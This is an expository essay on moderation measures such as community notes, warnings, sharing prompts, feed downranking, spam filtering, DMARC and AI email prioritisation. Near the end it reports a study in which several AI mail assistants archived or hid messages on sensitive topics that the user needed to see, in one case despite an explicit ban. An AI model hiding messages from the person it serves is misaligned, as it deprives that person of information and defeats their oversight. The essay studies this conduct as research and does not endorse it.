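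The shortage is now in ratings more than in notes. Arora, Aouidef and Goel report in *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) that submitted notes rose 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. X has let AI systems submit notes since July 2025. The AI system studied in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) got 13% of its notes published, a higher rate than 85% of human writers achieved. But human volunteers still have to rate the notes, so more AI notes can lengthen the wait for ratings.

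Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those behind several notes that X has already published. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to those X published, but the notes that X also published would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner. Arora and colleagues suggest reusing a note when its claim reappears. Of the posts they found on Bluesky, a rival network, that repeated a claim noted on X, 48% appeared after the note was public and could have carried it from the start. Their automatic matching was right 72.6% of the time, so labelling posts faster this way would have put more than a quarter of the reused notes on posts they did not fit.

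Authors also become more likely to delete a post once it carries a public note, by 32% according to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* and by 94% according to the published figures from Chuai and colleagues. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no measurable improvement in what corrected authors posted next.

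### A note beside the content or a screen in front of it

People can only respond to a warning they notice. In *Warnings That Work*, Kaiser, Mayer and Matias describe two Princeton experiments that borrowed methods from computer security research. In the first, participants looked up facts on Google, with warnings placed beside some of the search results. They mostly clicked on the flagged results anyway, and more than two-thirds later said they had not realized there was a warning. In the second, hundreds of online participants used a simulated search engine that covered flagged pages with an interstitial, a full-screen warning they had to dismiss to continue. Nearly everyone noticed it, and most either turned back or checked another source.

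It is less clear why the interstitials worked. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2021), the academic paper behind the article, tested several designs and found that neither understanding the warning nor fearing harm explained the change in behavior. People may have turned back largely because continuing took effort. If so, an interstitial will deter readers from a harmless page about as effectively as from a harmful one, and the service needs to be more confident that a page is harmful before using an interstitial than before adding a note.

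Web browsers provide the best field data. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million full-screen warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 9% of phishing warnings in Firefox and 18% in Chrome. When the browser warned that it could not verify a site's identity, they clicked through 33% of the time in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Those warnings are often false alarms caused by a badly configured website. Akhawe and Felt also suspected fatigue, because Firefox remembered the exceptions a user had made and Chrome did not, so Chrome users saw the same warnings repeatedly. Both browsers have since redesigned their warnings, so the exact rates are out of date, but they show that people can take a full-screen warning seriously for years if it is usually right.

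### Prompts before sharing and posting

Friction can also be added when someone is about to share content. In *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*, Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) report a randomized experiment at Facebook, where they all worked. When people in the treatment group tried to share a link that mentioned COVID-19, a screen showed basic facts about the website and directed them to Facebook's information center. They could continue or go back.

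When the warning appeared, people abandoned sharing 45.82% of the time, but they pressed "Go back" only 4.51% of the time. The rest of those who abandoned sharing tapped outside the box, which might reflect second thoughts, irritation or an accidental tap. Some people also give up on sharing when no warning appears, and Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues give no comparable rate for the control group. The warning therefore dissuaded people at most 45.82% of the time, and possibly much less often.

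The effect on what people saw is better evidence. Views of health links confirmed as misinformation fell by 12.90%, while views of all health links fell by 1.53%. The screen appeared on both accurate and inaccurate links, but the percentage drop was about eight times as large for misinformation. This suggests that many people can recognize a doubtful link once something makes them pause.

The same experiment measured habituation, the tendency to respond less to a warning each time it appears. Among people who saw the screen at least ten times, the rate of abandoned shares fell by 25 percentage points between the first and tenth viewings. Most of the drop came in the first five, and the rate then leveled off well above zero. Habituation makes false alarms more harmful, because each one also weakens the next warning. In the earlier example, where fewer than 2% of the filter's flags were correct,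 recipients would learn to dismiss the warning long before they encountered a real fraud. A service can slow habituation by saving its most intrusive warnings for the cases it is surest about.

Twitter tried two other prompts. In 2020 it began asking people who were about to share an article they had not opened whether they wanted to read it first. The company said that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, but it didn't publish the experiment in detail, and people who open an article don't necessarily read it. The second prompt asked people to reconsider a draft that a classifier judged offensive. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested it in a randomized experiment. People canceled 9% of the flagged drafts, revised 22% and sent 69% unchanged. The group that saw prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the group that didn't. That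 reduction is far smaller than the 31% of flagged drafts that people canceled or revised, presumably because some revisions were still offensive and the classifier missed other offensive tweets.

The mildest intervention is a general reminder that doesn't judge any particular post. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* describes a trial of 33 million Facebook users, some of whom saw ads asking them to think about accuracy. Among people who had shared misinformation before, the chance of sharing more in the next hour fell by 2.6%. The effect is tiny, but the ads cost little, need no classifier and can't lead to false accusations.

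### Do content warnings spare people distress?

Warnings on graphic or upsetting material are meant to protect viewers' feelings, and sharing hardly matters. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined 12 studies. People who received a warning were more anxious beforehand than people who did not, but they were just as distressed by the material and understood it equally well. Warnings either made no difference to whether people looked at the material or, in some circumstances, made them more likely to look.

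In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (2022), Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi studied the blurred screens that Instagram places over sensitive pictures. Most participants chose to uncover the pictures, and psychologically vulnerable people were no more likely than others to leave them covered.

On this evidence, content warnings do not prepare people emotionally. Blurring is useful because it gives people a choice: someone scrolling through a feed on a train won't see a corpse unless they choose to. Experiments that measure distress after viewing miss this benefit to people who would have looked away. Even if only one person in ten leaves the blur in place, that person may benefit a great deal, while the other nine lose a second each. But a warning also adds anxiety for everyone who reads it, including people whom the picture would not have bothered, so it is hard to justify on mild material.

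### When a warning only shifts responsibility

Companies usually judge labels by how much they reduce sharing. Wihbey, Kopec and Sandler, in *Informational Quality Labeling on Social Media*, argue that this is the wrong measure and that labels should help people make better judgments about sources and information. Sharing can fall without judgment improving. Slaughter and colleagues point out that people may stop reposting a post with a note attached because they don't want to be seen endorsing it, while still believing it. In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, AI labels worked as intended on the labeled falsehoods but left people slightly worse at judging posts overall.

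A warning protects people who see it in time, understand the particular risk and can easily act on it. In the earlier example of the property fund's email, a banner saying that the fund is not on the financial regulator's register, with a link to the register, gives the recipient a fact they could not easily have found alone. A banner reading "Be careful with this message" gives them nothing to check, and they will stop noticing it if it appears on half their mail. It mostly shifts blame to the recipient, because the service can still point to the warning after the money has gone. A company's statistics would count both banners equally.

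Even a good warning leaves the decision with the reader, which suits some harms much better than others. Nearly all the evidence above concerns falsehood, where the damage builds up over many readers, so a 25% cut in sharing is worthwhile. With a scam, one persuaded reader can lose everything, and the scammer can coach the victim past the warning ("your bank will tell you this is fraud, just click continue"). The browser data on phishing are encouraging, but someone who stumbles on a fake login page is easier to turn back than someone who has been talking to a supposed investment adviser for a month.

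Labeling a message as a possible threat does not make the target safer, because they have already read it. Dangerous instructions usually put someone other than the reader at risk. A warning that a recipe produces a toxic gas protects a curious teenager who might have tried it, but it also confirms to someone who wants to hurt people that the recipe works. The same is true when a chatbot adds a caution to a full answer.

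## What happens when harmful content is ranked lower?

A warning reaches only people who have already come across a post, while a feed's ranking affects how many people see it. X has published the code behind its "For You" feed, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of that code, explains how it orders posts. When someone opens the feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, scores them, keeps the 50 with the highest scores and shows 35. To score a post, a model estimates the probability that the person will take each of about sixty actions, such as liking, replying to or reporting it. The score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234.

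Suppose the model predicts a 40% chance that a viewer will like a post, a 2% chance that they will reply and a 0.1% chance that they will report it. The predicted like adds 0.2 to the post's score and the predicted reply adds 0.1, but the predicted report subtracts 0.234, leaving 0.066. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people have done. Some commentators therefore made a mistake when they divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Twitter's 2023 formula also gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which notes that platforms change these weights often.

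A post can be harmful even if a user is unlikely to report it. Someone who enjoys insults aimed at the other party won't report them, and someone who believes a scam has no reason to report it until the money is gone. To rank harmful posts lower for everyone, a service needs a classifier that evaluates the post itself.

### A penalty on four posts

The simplest way to use such a classifier is to subtract a penalty from each post's engagement score:

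adjusted score = engagement score − w × p

Here p is the probability that the post is harmful, and w is how much engagement the service would give up to avoid showing one harmful post. This applies the expected-cost rule from the email example to a list. In the invented feed below, w is 8. Of 1,000 people who open the feed, all see the first post, 600 reach the second, 300 the third and 100 the fourth.

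| Post | Engagement score | p | Adjusted score | Views before | Views after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults aimed at the other party's voters | 10 | 0.70 | 4.40 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A woman quoting abuse she has received | 9 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 600 | 300 |
| A friend's holiday photos | 7 | 0.02 | 6.84 | 300 | 1,000 |
| News about the town budget | 6 | 0.05 | 5.60 | 100 | 600 |

The ranking penalty cuts views of the insults by 90%. It also halves the audience of a woman who quoted the abuse to complain about it, because the classifier scored the words she quoted.

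A smaller penalty isn't always safer for her. If w is 4.3, the insults stay first with a score of 6.99, while her post falls to third with 6.85, just behind the photos at 6.91. Hers is the only post the penalty moves down, because the insults started with a bigger lead. A weak penalty can therefore leave the most engaging harmful posts in place while lowering harmless ones that were less popular.

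*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites evidence that posts at the top of real feeds also attract substantially more engagement. When thousands of candidates compete for 35 places, a post that loses a few points may not appear at all. If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, X's code ranks it below every other candidate.

### What people see, and how they feel about opponents

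The best-known test of downranking used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X without the company's involvement. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports the experiment, which involved 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer before the 2024 election. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start.

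After three days without changes, the extension moved all hostile posts far down the feed for one group and left it unchanged for a comparison group. A week later, the first group's exposure to hostile posts was 91.2% lower. Their feelings toward the other party were 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, although the uncertainty range was 0.15 to 4.06. In a parallel experiment, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day, and feelings cooled by 2.48 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but the difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

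Earlier experiments run with Meta had tested showing posts in chronological order and cutting posts from like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarization. Piccardi and colleagues argue that those changes were too diffuse because they altered who or what people saw without targeting hostility. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, gives them modest support. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X, and followed them for up to six months. Across the five rankers, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, compared with its growth of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler toward their own side, and support for political violence did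 not measurably change.

One of the five rankers promoted constructive posts, such as those showing curiosity or compassion, and its effect on polarization was too small to distinguish from chance. Another promoted the same posts and also demoted insults and outrage, and it reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations. The two rankers' results were not statistically different from each other, so demotion may help, but this comparison doesn't establish that it does. A third ranker, which only added news from credible sources, reduced polarization about as much as the second.

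All of these effects are small, but they may understate the effect a platform could have, because the extensions worked only on desktop browsers and participants could still see their ordinary feeds on their phones.

### Time spent and satisfaction

Platforms have a financial reason to keep toxic posts near the top if those posts keep people on the site. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do by hiding toxic text altogether on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. All 742 participants installed an extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from one group and left the other group's feeds intact.

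 On average, the toxicity of what the first group saw fell by 73%.

Those people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer ads there. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mostly other social media. A platform that ranks harmful content lower when its rivals don't may therefore lose some of its audience to them.

Studies disagree on how reranking feeds affects time spent on X. The first version of the study by Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change. The Decoder reports that in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, while ScienceBlog reports that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. Stray and colleagues found that their rankers, taken together, increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day but reduced it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2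 on Reddit. The studies differed in length and in what the rankers promoted, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

People who spend less time on a site aren't necessarily worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But people may have wanted more money to read hateful posts in future than to read similar neutral ones. Profanity didn't raise the payment they wanted, and they found the profane post more entertaining than a cleaner version. A penalty on "toxicity" that treats swearing and hatred alike will remove some posts that people enjoy and that do them no apparent harm.

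Surveys of user satisfaction also support demoting hostile posts, within limits. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users around the 2024 election. One group's feed favored posts likely to get a response. Another's demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters, and promoted constructive posts. After the election, people with the second feed enjoyed Bluesky more. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with the two rankers that inserted news or political posts that challenged stereotypes. The ranker that demoted toxic posts caused no statistically significant decline. People seem to mind unrequested additions more than the loss of hostile posts.

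Field studies have found mixed effects of less toxic feeds on users' own behavior. Hiding toxic posts made what people wrote 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, but the Bluesky feeds did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared.

### Asking users what they want

A service could avoid judging harm by ranking posts by what users say they want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with 806 Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated every tweet without knowing which list it came from.

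Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm showed people angrier tweets than the chronological list did, with more hostility toward the reader's opponents or allies. Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly more overall, but liked its political tweets less. The researchers then built a third list from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. This list was less angry and less hostile, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

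People's stated wishes can't replace a judgment about harm, since some users want to see their opponents insulted, but the two can be combined. When Milli and colleagues used hostility to break ties between tweets that a person wanted equally, the list became much less hostile without showing more tweets from that person's own side. This was a simulation with only about twenty tweets per person, and a platform would have far more to choose from.

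Turning personalization off is a blunter option. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that showed some users randomly drawn posts. Those users shared 20% fewer toxic posts over a month. People who had been seeking out toxic posts saw fewer of them, but those who had previously seen the least, some of whom had been avoiding them, saw about 13 instead of 10.

### Language models as rankers

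Language models can recognize kinds of hostility that a list of banned words would miss, but running them on every post for every user is slow and costly. LinkedIn tried using one to predict whether a member would click on each post. According to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), each post took hundreds of tokens (small pieces of text), and the system never outperformed the existing ranker. It did especially poorly on posts from a member's own network, because the strength of a relationship is hard to put into words. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), GPT-5 interviewed people about what they wanted and built feeds to match, but rating the posts took several minutes.

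The extension that Piccardi and colleagues built added only about three seconds when someone first opened the feed, because its language model only judged whether posts were hostile, and X still determined the rest of the order. This approach suits a harm penalty well because a service can estimate once how likely a post is to be harmful and reuse the estimate for everyone, whereas the chance that someone will click on the post differs from person to person.

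The reasons for a demotion are harder to find when a language model reorders the posts itself. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) could identify which cue its models followed when a post's topic suited the reader but its politics didn't, but could not explain why the models gave that cue more weight. A service that uses a separate harm score can at least see how many points a post lost.

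### Is downranking a mild action?

Downranking a single post does less damage than removing it, since the post stays up and the service can lift the penalty. This is the usual argument for downranking. But a service that regards downranking as mild will use it on more posts and on weaker evidence, so the total effect can be much larger.

Suppose a platform carries a million posts that would each get 1,000 views. It deletes the 1,000 posts it is most confident are harmful and downranks another 100,000, which reduces the views of each downranked post by a fifth. Suppose also that 10% of the deletions and half of the downranking decisions are mistakes.

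| | Deletion | Downranking |
|---|---|---|
| Posts affected | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Views lost per post | 1,000 | 200 |
| Total views removed | 1 million | 20 million |
| Views removed by mistake | 100,000 | 10 million |

In this invented example, the mild action removes 20 times as many views as the harsh one, and 100 times as many by mistake. The experiments suggest that this scale is realistic. If hostile posts make up 10.6% of a feed, cutting exposure to them by 91.2% changes nearly a tenth of what people see. Deleting every violent or graphic post on Facebook in early 2025 would have changed about 0.09% of what people saw. The comparison is rough because Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics.

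Another problem is that content can be hidden on weak evidence of harm. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid any text with a toxicity score above 0.3, an approach they chose to resemble platforms' own practice. A score of 0.3 is meant to indicate that about three in ten people would call the text toxic, so about seven in ten would not. At that threshold, the extension hid 7% of all posts, comments and replies.

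The total number of views lost doesn't settle which action is worse, because it also matters who bears the loss and how often. When a post is wrongly demoted, readers lose little because another post takes its place, but the author loses those readers. An author who loses a fifth of their views once may never be worse off in any way that matters, but the woman in the earlier example would lose readers every time she wrote about the abuse. Early likes and replies often help a post spread, so a small initial penalty can also grow. The browser-extension experiments did not measure authors' losses. Each changed the feeds of several thousand readers at most, too few for most authors to notice, and a platform that applied the same ranking to everyone would also change what authors chose to write.

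### Mistakes that nobody reports

When a service deletes a post by mistake, the author usually finds out and may complain. If it wrongly demotes the post instead, the author sees only a smaller audience and readers don't know what they missed. Even among people who had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds, 74.2% reported no effect on their experience in the study by Piccardi and colleagues, although that figure includes the comparison groups, whose feeds the researchers had not reranked.

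A post can also reach few people for reasons unrelated to harm. According to X's own published settings, a post's score drops by 25% when the viewer doesn't follow the author. If three posts by one author compete for a place in the same feed, the third keeps only 43.75% of its score. A third post shown to someone who doesn't follow the author therefore keeps about 33% of its score before anyone has judged it harmful. The author has no way to tell these routine reductions from a penalty for suspected abuse.

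X also applies stricter checks to posts from accounts that the viewer doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that X drops when the viewer follows the author. For posts from unfollowed accounts, X uses spam filters that catch more spam but also produce more false positives. This makes sense for readers, who didn't ask to see those accounts. It is harder on new authors, who have few followers and depend on other people finding their posts. An established author whose followers still respond as usual has little reason to suspect that nobody else can see the post.

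Complaints are as poor a guide to mistakes in downranking as they are for chatbots. If a service counts appeals as a sign of error, downranking will look far more accurate than deletion even when it is wrong more often. To find the real error rate, the service needs people to review a random sample of demoted posts. It can also exempt a small random share of suspect posts from the penalty and see how readers respond. Both methods cost money, and the second lets some harmful posts through. Notifying authors, as some laws require, would prompt complaints from the people with the most reason to complain, but it would also help spammers work out what triggers the penalty.

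## What does email show about moving suspect messages to a folder?

Email recipients know that the spam folder exists and can look through it, whereas people usually can't find out that a feed has demoted a post they would have read. Mistakes in folder routing are therefore easier to correct than mistakes in downranking, as long as people check the folder. A mail system also has several chances to act on a suspect message before routing it to a folder.

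### From the server to the folder

When the property fund's mail server tries to deliver an email, the recipient's server replies with a short numeric code. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard for checking senders' domains, describes the possible replies. A code starting with 5 rejects the message, and the fund's server then has to tell the fund that delivery failed. A code starting with 4 defers the message so that the fund's server can try again later, which suits temporary problems such as a failed lookup. A code starting with 2 accepts the message, but the receiving server can still throw it away without telling anyone, which is called a silent discard.

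A rejection is better for an honest fund than a silent discard, and in one way better than the spam folder, because the fund learns that the message failed and can telephone instead. The rejection can also give a reason, which helps an honest sender fix a faulty setting but may help an attacker get the next message through.

The server also checks whether the message comes from the domain in its "From" line, the address the recipient sees. This check, called DMARC, relies on two older tools. SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM is a digital signature that the domain attaches to its messages. A message passes DMARC if at least one of these two checks succeeds for a domain that matches the "From" line.

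Passing DMARC doesn't show that a sender is honest. If the fund is a fraud that registered its own domain, its email will pass. DMARC only stops fraudsters from using a real fund's exact domain, so they can still use a lookalike domain or a false display name.

A content filter then scores the message, and the score determines whether it arrives normally, with a warning banner, or in the spam folder. Many services also sort ordinary mail into tabs such as "Promotions" or "Other". *How Many Folders Do You Really Need?* (2016) cites a finding that 70% of users never create a folder, and argues for a few categories that are the same for everyone. Most users therefore have only the categories their provider supplies. Moving mail to a tab doesn't imply that the sender did anything wrong, so a provider can do it on much weaker evidence than it would need for the spam folder.

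### DMARC's three policies

DMARC also lets the owner of a domain publish a request about messages that use its name and fail the check.

| Policy | The owner's view of a message that fails | What a receiver that honors it does |
|---|---|---|
| None | No preference | Handles the message as it would have anyway |
| Quarantine | Suspicious, though possibly genuine | Keeps it out of the inbox, usually in the spam folder |
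| Reject | The use of the domain is not valid | Refuses it at the server, if other evidence agrees |

The organization being impersonated chooses among these graduated actions without having seen the message. A bank knows which servers send its mail, but it doesn't know that a customer gave it an old university address that forwards everything to another mailbox. Forwarded mail often fails SPF because it arrives from the university's server, so the bank's genuine message may depend entirely on its DKIM signature to pass authentication.

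Rejection does more harm on mailing lists. If a list relays a member's message and other members' servers reject it, the list's software may treat those members' addresses as dead and unsubscribe them, even though they didn't send the message or choose the policy.

For this reason, receivers must not reject a message solely because the domain's owner asked them to. When the only evidence is one failed check, they must treat the request as "quarantine", which makes the folder the default. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers take such precautions and that their advice is unlikely to change this.

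The standard also has a sensible procedure for making a domain's policy stricter. A domain whose users might post to mailing lists should publish "none" for at least a month, then "quarantine" for just as long, and compare the results before moving to "reject". Domain owners can use a test setting to ask receivers to apply the policy one level below the published one. Receivers should send domain owners daily summary reports, so that honest senders can find out if their own mail is failing.

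*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) dates the new version to May 20, 2026, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, moved DMARC onto its formal standards track. DMARC reports concern authentication, so the property fund can't learn from them that a content filter flagged its message over the 9% return.

### What the sender and the recipient can see

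An email that doesn't bounce may still never reach its reader, and the sender may not find out. *Primary care physicians report high trust in and usefulness of the Stockholm drug and therapeutic committee's list of recommended essential medicines* describes a survey that researchers emailed to the region's primary care doctors in 2015. The invitation went to 1,862 addresses without bouncing, but after two reminders, nobody at the largest private provider had replied. The researchers telephoned five of its doctors and learned that no one in the company had received the emails. Spam filters at several providers had caught them. The researchers noticed only because an entire company was silent, and they never found out how many other invitations had been filtered.

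The recipient has more power, because clicking "Not spam" restores the message and gives the filter a correction to learn from. But only people who check the folder make corrections, and attackers can supply false ones. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) found in *Spam or ham?* that spammers were using hijacked webmail accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages.

It is uncertain how many people check their spam folders. In Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008), 52% of more than 1,000 respondents said they regularly checked for misfiled mail and 12% said they never did. The respondents were visitors to a computer security website, who are probably more careful than most people. ZeroBounce's *Email Statistics Report*, updated in January 2026, says that 76% of people check their spam folders, 25% check only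 a few times a year and 14% never check. It also says that a quarter never open the Promotions tab. These figures are a rough guide at best, because ZeroBounce sells services to email marketers and the 76% and 14% leave a tenth of respondents unaccounted for. Both surveys rely on self-reports.

Someone who looks in the folder may still leave a good message there. *Oh, sh\*t! I actually opened the document!* (2024) studied people reading email in virtual-reality headsets. Seventeen participants who saw a spam banner on a legitimate test email were content to leave it in the spam folder. The email may not have mattered to them, and someone waiting for a job offer would presumably look harder. Still, the folder and its banner make the recipient suspicious before they read the message. An honest stranger such as the property fund has to overcome that suspicion, whereas the recipient would probably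 recognize a friend's message at once.

### How often do filters get it wrong?

The lowest reported false-positive rates come from companies that sell filters. *Response Audit of an Internet Survey of Health Care Providers and Administrators* (2008) reports that some commercial services guaranteed no more than one false positive in 10,000 messages, and that MessageLabs claimed one in 333,333.

Claims like these are hard to check. If a tester sends a filter n legitimate messages and it loses none, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true loss rate is below about 3/n. Confirming the MessageLabs figure would take about a million legitimate messages with none lost. Androutsopoulos and colleagues did measure the losses of an early filter, which was primitive by today's standards. At its strictest setting, it lost roughly one legitimate message in 1,200.

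The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured against all mail or only legitimate mail. If nine-tenths of incoming mail is spam, one false positive per 333,333 messages is one per 33,333 legitimate messages.

An accurate average error rate can still mislead senders because filters' mistakes are not independent. A filter that flags one copy of a survey invitation will probably flag every copy. This is how a whole company in Stockholm lost its mail. An error rate of one in 10,000 could mean that every sender occasionally loses a message, or that a few senders lose nearly everything. Those few can do little about it if nobody tells them.

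Some comparisons leave out false positives. A 2012 test by the research firm Cascade Insights ranked Hotmail's filter first, Gmail's a close second and Yahoo's a distant third. Virus Bulletin's *'Hotmail and Gmail have best spam filter' says Cascade spam test* (2012) noted that the test did not count legitimate mail that the filters caught, so a filter that sent every message to the spam folder would have ranked first. None of these figures describes a filter in use today, so they are more useful for learning how to read such claims than for judging how well current filters work.

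### What a missed message can cost

Court records show the consequences of missed mail unusually clearly because legal notices have deadlines and someone has to explain missing them. *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2017) concerns a law firm that had set its filter to delete suspected spam permanently without notifying the recipient. The firm's computer consultant warned that the filter was unreliable, and the firm declined to pay for an outside filtering service.

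In March 2014, a court clerk emailed a law firm an order making its client pay the other side's legal fees. The clerk's log showed that the firm's server had accepted the message, but the firm said it learned of the order only after the deadline to appeal had passed. Nobody could prove that its spam filter had deleted the email, because the firm kept no logs or backups. The court refused to reopen the matter. *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity to Appeal*, a warning from the lawyers' insurer LMICK, puts the fees at up to $1 million.

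Milder actions have had similar results. Bloomberg Law's *Home Depot Beats Worker Injury Suit Due to Attorney Email Snafu* (2021) describes a man who sued Home Depot over an injury. His lawyer's email system put the notice of the company's key motion under "Other", the lawyer missed the deadline and the man lost his case. Every earlier notice had gone to the main inbox, and according to the Federalist Society's *A Cautionary Tale of E-Filing*, the lawyer did not regularly monitor the "Other" folder. Damast's *BIA Holds Attorney Responsible for Missing Electronic Notice that Went to Spam* describes an immigration appeal in which the lawyer found the schedule for written arguments in a spam folder only after the appeals board had dismissed the case.

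So deletion, a category tab and a spam folder all had the same result for the client, who had no access to the lawyer's mailbox. These cases can't show how often filters bury important mail, because people don't go to court over notices that arrived. They do show that a supposedly mild measure like a tab offers no protection when the recipient doesn't expect to find anything important there. The Home Depot notice may have been especially easy to miss because the lawyer had learned from the earlier ones to look elsewhere.

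The courts put the responsibility on the recipient. In the Florida case, the opposing firm had a paralegal check the court's website every three weeks, and the judges thought the losing firm should have done something similar. Kelsey (2025), writing for the same court in *Hanniford, Hanniford v. United Services Automobile Association*, repeated the point in a case where lawyers missed a deadline for reasons unrelated to spam. That is a fair demand of lawyers, who can check a public record, but someone whose job offer goes to the spam folder has no such record to check.

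### When an AI decides what the recipient reads

Gmail, Outlook and Apple Mail can now use AI to summarize messages, and some versions also pick out the ones that seem most important. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) cites a Microsoft report in which 64% of surveyed users of the company's AI assistant, Copilot, said it helped them spend less time processing email. The paper also cites a six-month experiment at 66 firms, in which workers with a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email. Neither figure measures how many important messages people missed as a result.

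Prioritizing mail can push a suspect message to the top of the inbox, a risk that a spam filter doesn't create. The fund's email offers money and sets a Friday deadline, so a model that looks for urgency might rank it first. A one-line summary might keep the 9% return and drop the unfamiliar address that would have made the recipient suspicious. A doctor's office note that doesn't sound urgent could end up far down the inbox. If the spam filter and the prioritizing model don't share their scores, the model can promote a message that the filter nearly sent to the spam folder.

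An AI assistant may also serve someone other than the recipient. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested this with six models. Each model sorted inboxes of 20 messages for a product manager called Alex, and could forward a message, flag it as urgent, draft a reply or archive it. The instructions named a sensitive topic, either billing complaints or a competitor's product. Some versions told the model that its performance depended on keeping Alex focused on "core work" and that messages on the topic counted against it. Others varied the model's freedom, from a ban on letting the topic affect its choices to permission to archive or hide such messages.

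The researchers measured how much more often models archived a message Alex should have seen, or merely drafted a reply to it, when it concerned the sensitive topic. When the instructions allowed hiding messages, the gap was 25 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 72 for Llama 3.3 70B, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 in between. Claude Opus 4.7 showed almost no gap under any instructions. GPT-5.5 showed a small gap when the instructions suggested handling the topic "quietly", but none when they openly allowed hiding. Under the explicit ban, Llama still had a gap of about 20 points, while the other five models had gaps below 6.

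Zaman and colleagues conclude that instructions matter more than stated incentives, which they describe as inert. This holds on average, but Gemini and Grok, two of the six models, don't fit the pattern. On the study's measure of sensitivity, Gemini scored 0.203 for incentives and 0.210 for instructions, and Grok scored 0.187 and 0.166. The average is low largely because Claude and GPT-5.5 hardly responded to either. For a company that deploys Gemini or Grok as a mail assistant, a line about performance targets may not be harmless.

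A model with permission to hide messages is following the company's orders, but Alex is the one who misses the complaints. An archived message is as recoverable as one in the spam folder, but it may be harder to find, because a spam folder collects the suspect mail in one place and Alex has no reason to search the archive for a complaint that nobody mentioned.

A model can also favor some senders without being told to. AlDahoul and colleagues had five models play a professor answering emailed requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV. In a pilot, each model considered one request at a time and approved them all, whatever the sender's country. The researchers then made the models choose between two people, one from a richer "Global North" country and one from the "Global South". Averaged over both orders of presentation, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the South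 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 81% and GPT-4o 75%. Two small models favored the person from the North. Llama 3.1 8B chose the person from the South 30% of the time and Gemma 3n 15%.

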